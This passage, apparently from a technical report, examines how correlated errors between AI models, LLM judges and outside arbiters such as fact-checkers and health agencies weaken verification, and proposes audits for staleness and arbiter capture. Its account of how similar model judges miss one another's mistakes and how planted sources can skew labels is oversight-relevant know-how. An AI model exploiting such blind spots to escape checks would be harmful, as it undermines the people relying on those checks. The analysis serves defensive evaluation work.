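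Correlation also accounts for a larger share of false agreement as checkers improve. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, chance produces 4% false agreement, and a ρ of 0.3 adds another 4.8 percentage points. If each accepts only 2%, chance produces 0.04% and the same ρ adds 0.59 points, which is nearly all of their false agreement.

### How an outside arbiter comes to share a model's mistakes

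Two judges can make the same errors without any contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions among the common causes that correlate people's votes. For example, one misleading press release might mislead both a fact-checker and a model. Arbiters and models are also connected in four more direct ways, and the available figures mostly measure how much information passes through each connection, not how many errors do.

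The model may have trained on the arbiter's own pages. In a survey of 141 organisations for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62.8% said they did not block AI companies' crawlers, 14.6% said they did, and the rest weren't sure. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) repeats a 2023 estimate that Wikipedia supplied 3% to 5% of ChatGPT's training data, but the estimate is too old and indirect to describe current models. A model that has learnt a fact-checker's verdict will tend to repeat it, right or wrong. If the developer later asks the fact-checker to confirm the model's answer, the fact-checker is partly confirming its own earlier verdict.

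Arbiters may also copy one another or rely on the same sources. In the same survey, 81% of fact-checkers had worked with other fact-checkers in 2025, and the share collaborating with some partner at least monthly rose from 35.3% to 58.4% in a year. Working together is different from copying, and it may catch mistakes. A search found no studies of how often fact-checkers depend on the same source. The network's code requires members to document their sources, so researchers could compare them.

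In the third route, errors pass from models to arbiters. The International Fact-Checking Network found that 77.4% of fact-checking organisations used AI for research or gathering information and 30.7% for writing or editing. The share using no AI fell to 5.1%, from 20% a year earlier. If a fact-checker's research tool runs on a model like the one the developer is checking, the fact-checker and the developer's model may miss the same document. Developers often can't tell from a published verdict whether this could have happened. Of the organisations that answered a question on disclosure, 40% said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check, while 51.5% said the question did not apply to them.

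AI-written text also gets into encyclopedias. Wiki Education, a charity that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through an AI detector, which flagged 178, or about 6%. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, more than two-thirds of the flagged articles cited sources that did not support the text. Newcomers on one charity's courses wrote these articles, so the figures don't describe Wikipedia as a whole.

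In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles, with limited exceptions such as suggested refinements to an editor's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). This rule is hard to enforce because detectors make mistakes. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes using a detector's flags to choose text for closer examination, not as proof. Grokipedia is the extreme case of a reference work with model-generated text, since a language model drafts and maintains its entries.

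Retrieval doesn't reliably give a model sources that are independent of other models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), a detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. Many of those pages may be accurate, but a chatbot that cites them may be relying on another model's output.

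An invented fact could pass through all of these routes. Suppose a model makes up the date of a battle, and an editor pastes it into an encyclopedia. A fact-checker's AI tool finds the article, and the next model trains on both the article and the fact-check. A grader built from the encyclopedia then rewards that model for giving the date. Three apparently separate sources now agree, but all of them trace back to the same invention. The figures above make each step plausible, but they don't show how often an error passes through every step.

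### When another agreeing source adds nothing

Goldman's proof that a guru's blind followers add nothing to the guru's word also covers many less obvious cases. Suppose expert X accepts a claim, and a listener has already taken that into account. If expert Y accepts it too, the listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is false)

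For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement is evidence for X's claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

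To calculate this ratio for the model and arbiter in the table, suppose the model accepts 95% of the true claims that the arbiter accepts. If their errors are independent, the model also accepts 10% of the false claims the arbiter accepts, so its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. At ρ = 0.3, the model accepts 246 of the arbiter's 500 mistakes, or 49%, and the multiplier falls to 1.9. If the model repeats all 500 mistakes, the multiplier is 0.95, so its agreement no longer raises the odds.

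Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. The second expert can reach the conclusion separately, like a second eyewitness or someone who runs a new experiment. Or the second expert can start from the first expert's reasons and test them against objections the first never considered. A fact-checker who cites a rival's article can still add evidence by checking the documents behind it.

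In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may choose their leaders well. If one health agency adopts a second agency's verdicts only after inspecting its methods, the adoption is evidence that the second agency is reliable, even if nobody rechecked the claim at hand. A developer who has already measured the second agency's error rate learns much less from the adoption, so it is a poor reason to count the two agencies as two votes.

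### How many independent judges a panel contains

Developers often use several models as judges and go by the majority. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the votes are independent, then the probability that the majority is right increases toward one as the group grows.

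Common causes break the independence assumption, and repairing it is difficult. Votes can be treated as independent if the shared circumstances are held fixed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some circumstances will be misleading, such as a trial in which a lying witness seems honest, and that most voters are then more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters in those circumstances makes a wrong majority more likely.

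Groups can still be worth consulting. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem without the usual independence assumption, in which large crowds do better than small groups but are still fallible. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. A panel of models trained on much the same web data may not meet that condition, however many the developer adds.

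If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average error of n independent judges has 1/n of the variance of a single judge's error. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so averaging n such judges reduces the variance as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges with ρ = 0.44 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. Even an unlimited number of them would count as only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

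Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that correlation by having nine models from seven companies pick the better of two answers 1,000 times. On three tests of language understanding, the same panel was equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 items in one of those tests and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The best single model matched or beat the majority in every test, but a developer would need the correct answers to identify it.

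Ambiguous sentences in the language tests don't explain most of the overlap in the models' errors. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings. But on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

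The effective number is a rough guide, and it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li (2026) got an effective number of 2.3 to 3.8 by matching one property of human panels and 4.2 to 6.5 by matching another. Kohli's kind of measure gave about two for the same 32 judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations, several of them variants of the same model, counted as about 2.6. These studies used different models and tasks, but all found far less independent evidence than the number of judges would suggest.

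### Which models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

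Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for such similarities. Better models may be converging on the same beliefs. The pattern could also arise because the questions they still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this bias with a similarity measure based on Cohen's kappa. They calculated the observed agreement from the probabilities that two models gave to each possible answer, and the agreement expected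 by chance from the models' accuracy. Two different wrong answers therefore count as a disagreement, and two accurate models don't look similar merely because both are usually right.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-form answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This matters for weak-to-strong training because students gained more from supervisors unlike themselves.

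Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight judges with leading commercial ones on choosing the better of two answers. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

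The correlation between commercial and open models was only 0.07. Adding five open judges to a panel of six commercial ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so a developer shouldn't choose judges only for their independence.

Shared errors can also make the evidence for a difference between two AI systems look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence with one that counted each item once. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when every vote counted separately.

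Judges with different designs can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ordinary language models alongside Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. On the answers where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. The study counted disagreement with human raters as error, so Jev and the language models might have been applying the same stricter standard. Even so, a developer who trains a classifier on an arbiter's verdicts shouldn't assume that a language model will catch the classifier's mistakes.

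### Changing families and testing without an answer key

One possible remedy is to have a model from one family check a model from another. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. They read each model's judgment of a claim with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it slightly increased false agreement, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

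Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by looking up who made the models. At the probes' error rates of roughly 20%, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The formula suggests that independence matters more for accurate checkers. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by about 16%. If each accepts 2%, the same change reduces it by about 26%. The disappointing result for model families might therefore not apply to a very accurate arbiter.

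Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a lower bound that can be computed without knowing this. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, a pair might be "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both statements is wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is false.

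In their illustration, two checkers both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true one. The lower bound is therefore 6%, while actual false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, both checkers accept only the false statement, which looks the same as agreement on the truth.

On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the test could prove that 2% to 11% were false without an answer key. Half of the statements in the datasets were false by design, so these shares would be lower for ordinary text. A developer could run this test on a grader that uses an encyclopedia by sending it claims and their opposites. The test is less practical with a fact-checker, who usually rules on a claim only once. A low score isn't reassuring on its own, because a checker that never contradicts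 itself will score zero however often it is wrong.

### The missing comparison with arbiters

All these studies compare models with other models. A search found no study that measures how often a model accepts the same false claim as a fact-checker, encyclopedia or agency. Tests that score models against PolitiFact can't measure this, because they mark a model's answer correct when it matches PolitiFact's mistake.

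Arbiters may share fewer errors with models than models share with each other, since a regulator may have raw trial data and a reporter can telephone a witness. Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten people counted as about four to six independent judges, roughly twice as many as the nine models did, although this doesn't show how often people and models make the same mistakes. On the other hand, models train on arbiters' pages, and arbiters increasingly use models. The correlations among models are therefore only a rough guide, and a developer who wants the figure for a particular arbiter has to measure it.

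### Auditing a sample from primary evidence

An auditor can measure the overlap by checking a sample of claims again from the original evidence:

1. Draw claims like those the pipeline will handle, in sufficient numbers to include a few hundred false ones. Do not leave out the claims that the model and the arbiter both accept, because those are the only place false agreement can occur.
2. Record the arbiter's verdict and the model's, with dates. Test the model once without retrieval and once as users will meet it. If retrieval makes the two agree much more often, the model may be copying the arbiter.
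3. Give the claims to specialists who see neither verdict. They should work from trial data, court records, statutes or original recordings. They should avoid the arbiter's pages, articles that rely on them, and AI research tools.
4. Among the claims the specialists find false, count those that the model accepted, those that the arbiter accepted, and those that both accepted.
5. Among the true claims, count those that both rejected. A filter would delete these without either checker objecting.

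The specialists must reach their answers independently of the arbiter. If they take their answers from it, the arbiter will appear in the audit to make no errors, and therefore to share none with the model.

Suppose the specialists find 400 false claims, with these results:

| | Arbiter accepts | Arbiter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Model rejects | 16 | 304 | 320 |
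| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The model accepts 20% of the false claims and the arbiter accepts 10%, so independent errors would produce 2% false agreement. The observed figure is 24/400, or 6%. Rearranging the formula gives

ρ = (0.06 − 0.20 × 0.10) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.33

The arbiter catches 56 of the model's 80 mistakes, while an independent arbiter of the same accuracy would catch about 72. The 95% confidence interval for false agreement runs from about 4% to 9%. The sample is therefore large enough to show that the errors are not independent, but too small to measure the overlap precisely. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time on the main test, and rarer mistakes need larger samples.

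If only 5% of ordinary claims are false, specialists would have to check about 8,000 to find 400 false ones. The auditor can reduce that number by sampling doubtful claims more heavily and then weighting the results to match the proportions in the real pipeline. The sample must still include some claims that look uncontroversial, because a mistake that everyone shares won't look doubtful to anyone.

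The specialists will make some mistakes too. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their correct answers, and the estimated correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226, so random mistakes may do little harm. A mistaken belief that the specialists share with the arbiter is more serious, because the audit would record it as the truth. A second specialist from a different institution can catch some of these shared mistakes by checking part of the sample.

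Finally, the auditor should use dated copies of the arbiter's pages to trace each shared error to its origin. If the model's training ended before the arbiter published its verdict, the model can't have learnt the error from that page, and both may have relied on an older source. A second arbiter that uses different documents could then help. If the arbiter published first and the model repeats its wording, the model probably learnt the error there. The developer should then stop counting the model's agreement as confirmation and get a second opinion from someone who has examined the original evidence.

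## Keeping verdicts current

A verdict can become outdated after a developer copies it. The model and the arbiter may also agree on an outdated fact because both learnt it when it was true, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

### Where the delay comes from

Lag starts when the facts or the evidence change, and it can build up at every stage before the model's answer changes.

| Stage | Common causes of delay | What retrieval can do |
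|---|---|---|
| The arbiter notices the change | Nobody reports it, or staff are working on other claims | Nothing |
| The arbiter revises its verdict and publishes it | Committees, disagreement, legal procedure | Nothing |
| The developer copies the new verdict | The developer rarely makes copies, or made only one | Cut the wait to days or hours |
| The model trains on the copy, or a search index adds it | Training is expensive and infrequent | Replace retraining with an index update |
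| The model's answer changes | Older text in the training data or search results | Show the model the new verdict, which it may not use |

Makena shows that an arbiter can take years to revise a verdict. The drug remained FDA-approved for more than three years after a trial found no benefit, so even a chatbot that checked the FDA's website every hour would still have found it listed as approved. Grokipedia's five-month halt in edits was a similar delay.

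### How much of a copied collection is out of date

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose verdicts change at random at an average rate of λ per year, and the developer replaces all its copies every T years. After t years, a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the copies is out of date. Averaging this from one refresh to the next gives

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If λ is 0.15, roughly 15% of verdicts change each year. Refreshing the copies every two years leaves about 14% of them stale on average. The stale share rises from zero just after a refresh to 26% just before the next one.

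This formula compares the copies with the arbiter's latest verdicts. If the arbiter itself takes D years to publish each change, the share that is out of date compared with the facts is

1 − e^(−λD) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table uses λ = 0.15 again.

| Developer refreshes its copies | Arbiter publishes changes at once | Arbiter takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| Every year | 7.1% | 20.1% |
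| Every month | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Every day | 0.02% | 13.9% |

A developer who copies verdicts every day from an arbiter that is slow to update them does no better than one who copies every two years from an arbiter that updates promptly. Once a developer copies monthly, nearly all the remaining staleness comes from the arbiter, so copying more often barely helps.

The model assumes that every verdict is equally likely to change, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that a tenth of the verdicts change at a rate of 1.5 a year and the rest never do. The average rate is still 0.15 a year, but with a refresh every two years, only 6.8% of the collection is stale, compared with 68% of the verdicts that change. The changing verdicts probably cover many of the subjects people ask about most, such as current office-holders, prices and outbreaks, so staleness can be a serious problem even when the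 average is low.

### Answer keys that have aged

Benchmarks are an extreme case, because developers often keep using an answer key for years without updating it. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and, in July 2025, searched the web for the current answers. One answer key still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

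| Benchmark | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated answers among those | Outdated answers in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |

An outdated answer key penalizes the best-informed models most. GPT-4o-mini, the best informed of the eight models in the study, gave an up-to-date answer that the key marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the questions whose answers can change. On TruthfulQA, this lowered its total score by about 4.5 points, enough to reverse a close ranking. A developer who used the key to reward a model would train it to give outdated answers.

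These figures are somewhat uncertain because some of the apparent ageing is search error. The search system's answers were right in about 90% of the cases that people checked. A benchmark's age is also a poor guide to how outdated it is. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA are about five years apart, but almost the same share of their changeable questions have outdated answers.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, so it can be used to test the effect of old documents. Without the passage, a small Qwen model agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key. With the passage, it agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often than with current facts. Retrieving an old document can therefore make an answer less current.

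### What retrieval has and hasn't fixed

Retrieval has made chatbots much quicker to pick up new facts. Tech Brew (2025) reported in October on a study in which chatbots struggled to keep up with new European leaders and the new pope. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test that asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories from the same day. The best three answered 93.7% to 95.6% correctly.

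Most of the remaining errors came from the search. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the model had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had answered from a different source on the same broad subject. When it found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% for the other five regional services, partly because the systems used English pages instead. Scores also dropped by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer without being given options. An audit of whether a chatbot is up to date should therefore cover every language its users speak and use free-form questions.

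The BBC had already published the answers to these questions, whereas Full Fact tested models just before it published each fact-check and again afterwards. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim. Over five months, the charity listed 33 errors from before publication and six from after. Some of the 33 involved several models making mistakes about the same claim.

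Publishing the fact-checks seems to have helped. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself afterwards, and in other cases Grok and a Gemini model cited the new fact-checks. But five of the six later errors were repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, still called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. In the sixth, which was new, Grok stopped accepting a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani but denied that he was mayor of New York.

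Readers can't calculate an error rate from the list because it doesn't include the number of questions the models answered correctly. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. OpenAI also said the developer interface differed from ordinary ChatGPT, and that links to social media posts were a poor substitute for the images themselves. Many of the questions did involve images, so some of the errors reflect trouble identifying a picture more than lag.

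The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard got a more encouraging result from a test of 30 questions they wrote about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. NewsGuard had fact-checks on these stories, which is consistent with chatbots being more reliable once somebody has published a verdict. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had suggested that chatbots did badly in June 2025 for the same reason, because news moved faster than the fact-checks they could find.

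### When medical guidance changes

Even a current document in front of the model doesn't guarantee a current answer. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. They describe three test conditions:

1. The model receives the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline.
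2. It receives only the old recommendation.
3. It receives neither.

They report scores only for the first condition, so the study doesn't show how much the new evidence improved the answers. It does show that problems remain when the evidence is available. A GPT-5 grader judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the change. The table shows four of the 14 models.

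| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

An answer can be incomplete without being outdated. For example, it may give the new treatment but omit the age group it applies to. The smallest Qwen model, which the researchers studied most closely, wrongly kept old guidance in only 5.9% of its answers, so most of its incomplete answers had some other problem. Omissions can still be dangerous. Two doctors reviewed 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect.

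Outdated guidance remained most often when a recommendation had changed only in part. The Qwen model kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added something new. When the researchers told the model to prioritize the new evidence, the overall rate of outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed. A developer can use such an instruction to reduce outdated advice but shouldn't expect it to make answers much more complete.

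A larger benchmark from March 2026 suggests that outdated advice is hard to trace because models usually can't name the guideline behind it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, drew 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and built a conversation around each. The eight models, all released by August 2025, could identify the recommendation in a conversation 71% to 90% of the time, but could name the guideline it came from only 4% to 30% of the time. When a model can't name the guideline, it also can't tell a doctor which edition its advice is based on. The models followed the recommendation in 22% to 63% of cases.

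The low adherence figures don't measure lag directly, because the benchmark doesn't compare old and new editions. Its guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international bodies and span ten years, so some may conflict, and a model could lose marks for following a different reputable guideline. Still, users have little chance of spotting outdated advice by its tone. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that a system without the new guidance will present the old guidance as confidently as settled knowledge.

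### Airborne spread and the "man-made" virus

Two cases from the COVID-19 pandemic show what can happen when an arbiter or a platform gives a firm verdict too early. At the end of March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared in a Twitter post, later quoted by Gulf News, that COVID was "NOT airborne". WHO's scientific brief of 29 March, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), was more careful. It attributed spread mainly to droplets and contact, and said airborne transmission might be possible during certain medical procedures. It also noted that the American and European disease-control agencies already recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

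The wording then changed in steps:

- On 1 April 2020, a group of scientists wrote to WHO about airborne transmission. Hundreds had signed an open letter by July, according to UN News' *WHO to issue new brief on airborne transmission* (2020).
- On 9 July, WHO replaced its March brief. It still considered aerosols, the tiny particles that can float in air, unlikely to be a significant source of spread, as the American public radio station WHYY reported.
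- In December 2020, it said aerosol transmission could occur in specific settings, particularly crowded and poorly ventilated rooms, according to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).
- On 23 December 2021, it used the word "airborne" for this ordinary spread, which Nature's timeline, *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, records as its first use of the term.

The lag was about nine months if measured to the first clear acceptance of aerosol spread in ordinary rooms, or nearly 21 if measured to the adoption of the word "airborne". A developer who had used the March tweet to label "COVID is airborne" as false would have needed to notice the December 2020 change, which didn't explicitly reverse that label. Software that searched for "airborne" would have missed the change for another year.

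On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health organisations, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it would remove. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), a company log that Facebook updated into 2021, lists it alongside the claim that vaccines cause autism. On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made, citing ongoing investigations and consultation with public health experts. The change came as President Biden ordered aides to look into the virus's origin, according to Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021).

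When Facebook reversed its rule, it stopped treating an unresolved question as settled, but it didn't establish that the claim was true. The log doesn't record whether WHO had called the claim false, so the mistake may have arisen when Facebook turned expert advice into a list of banned claims. Anyone who had built a training set from the removed posts would still have had the "false" labels after Facebook dropped the rule.

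An outdated fact-check could also affect thousands of posts. In April 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 posts per article.

### When it is right to wait

Arbiters have a good reason to be slow to update their verdicts. In Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), the epidemiologist May Chu said WHO tends to be conservative in its recommendations to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect. Early findings often turn out to be wrong, and an arbiter that followed each one would keep reversing itself.

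How well waiting prevents errors depends on how often early evidence holds up. Suppose 100 early studies each suggest that an accepted verdict is wrong, and 30 of them are right. Switching at once would produce 70 wrong verdicts, while waiting would leave only 30 in place, so waiting is better. But if leaving a wrong verdict in place does four times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct one, the arbiter should switch whenever the early evidence has more than a 20% chance of being right.

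Chu's defence is weaker for the March 2020 message, because WHO did more than wait. In its brief, WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that reported no airborne transmission, and called for more research on whether the air in patients' rooms contained live virus. That might have justified saying that nobody had yet shown airborne spread outside special procedures, but not that COVID was "NOT airborne". According to Nogrady (2024), Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said in November 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence available at the time.

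An arbiter can also change its advice before it changes its view of the facts. The American and European agencies advised airborne precautions in March 2020 without having to prove that the virus usually spread through the air. A fairly low probability can justify precautions but not a statement of fact.

Consistently waiting for evidence would have ruled out both WHO's denial and Facebook's ban. Caution is therefore a good reason to leave a question open, but not to call a claim false until someone proves it.

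### Dates, expiry times and re-testing

Developers can start by recording when the arbiter last reviewed the evidence for each verdict, when it published the verdict, when the developer copied it, and when a new verdict replaced it. They should also keep old verdicts so they can find the labels, rewards and filters that relied on them. In a benchmark, putting the date in the question keeps many answers from going out of date. For example, "Which country had the most people in 2015?" will still have the same answer in ten years.

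Each copy should also have an expiry time based on how fast its subject changes. By the formula, keeping the average stale share below 2% requires a refresh about every three months if λ is 0.15, but about every ten days if λ is 1.5. WHO's March 2020 brief had an expiry time of two years, but WHO replaced it after 102 days. Once a verdict expires, the pipeline should stop using it to reward or penalise answers until someone checks it. Software can do much of this checking by comparing the arbiter's current page with the saved copy.

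Such checks can confirm only that the arbiter still holds its view. To catch an arbiter whose view is out of date, the developer has to watch for major new studies and for disagreement between comparable bodies, such as the split over airborne precautions that WHO's own brief described.

The developer needs a "not yet settled" label for questions on which the evidence is unresolved. For these questions, a training filter would keep pages on either side, a grader would penalise unjustified certainty in either direction, and a chatbot would say who holds which view and as of what date. Campaigners can use the label to keep a debunked claim in circulation, so the developer should require substantial new evidence or a real gap in the old evidence before applying it, and should set a date for review. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism wouldn't qualify. One agency's change of position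 isn't enough, because agencies sometimes change their pages for political reasons.

Finally, developers should keep a list of verdicts that have changed and test the model on them after every update, using the product that users have. The test should check separately whether the answer includes the new guidance, leaves out the old guidance, and keeps the conditions attached to the new guidance. If a model retains outdated content as often as the small Qwen model did, a test of 50 changes has about a 95% chance of catching at least one case. The test should also include verdicts that haven't changed, since a model could otherwise do well by announcing a change every time.

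Running the test with and without retrieval helps locate the fault. A model that fails only without retrieval will give the old answer whenever the search fails. If a model fails even when given the new verdict, copying verdicts more often won't help, and the developer will have to retrain it or check its answers before users see them.

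## Detecting capture and manipulation of the arbiter

A developer who copies an arbiter's verdicts every day will pick up bad changes as quickly as corrections. To detect capture, the developer has to find out why a verdict changed as well as when.

### Four routes to capture

New leaders can change an institution's verdicts. Governments appoint the heads of most health agencies, and those heads have a lawful say in policy. Some also correct real mistakes, so a changed verdict soon after an appointment is worth investigating but doesn't prove capture.

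Funders and customers can also shape verdicts, often without giving any instructions. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. That figure covers only research papers, but agencies and encyclopedias use such papers as sources. To check for this influence, an auditor can compare an arbiter's verdicts on its funders with its verdicts on their competitors.

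Threats against an arbiter mostly work by preventing rulings. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon afterwards became chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft to ask about their dealings with the rating company NewsGuard. An official can make a rating company's customers nervous with a letter like that without disputing any of its ratings. An arbiter under threat may stop ruling on a subject, so auditors should count its rulings by subject each month as well as check whether they are right.

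Outsiders can also plant material in the sources that an arbiter or a retrieval system reads. The arbiter's staff may then repeat a falsehood even if they are honest and careful.

### Why a captured arbiter is worse than a noisy one

Suppose two arbiters each give 10,000 verdicts, 250 of them about vaccines, and each makes 200 mistakes. One arbiter's mistakes are scattered at random, while a government controls what the other says about vaccines.

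| | Scattered mistakes | Captured on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overall | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Wrong among 250 vaccine verdicts | 5 (2%) | 200 (80%) |
| Wrong among 9,750 other verdicts | 195 (2%) | 0 |

Two arbiters may each get 2% of their verdicts wrong, one with scattered mistakes and the other with mistakes that favor one side of a particular subject. An auditor who checks 500 random verdicts from each will find about ten mistakes and score the arbiters the same. The auditor can tell them apart only by sorting the mistakes by subject and by which side they favor. The one-sided mistakes also do more harm in training, because a model learns them instead of averaging them out.

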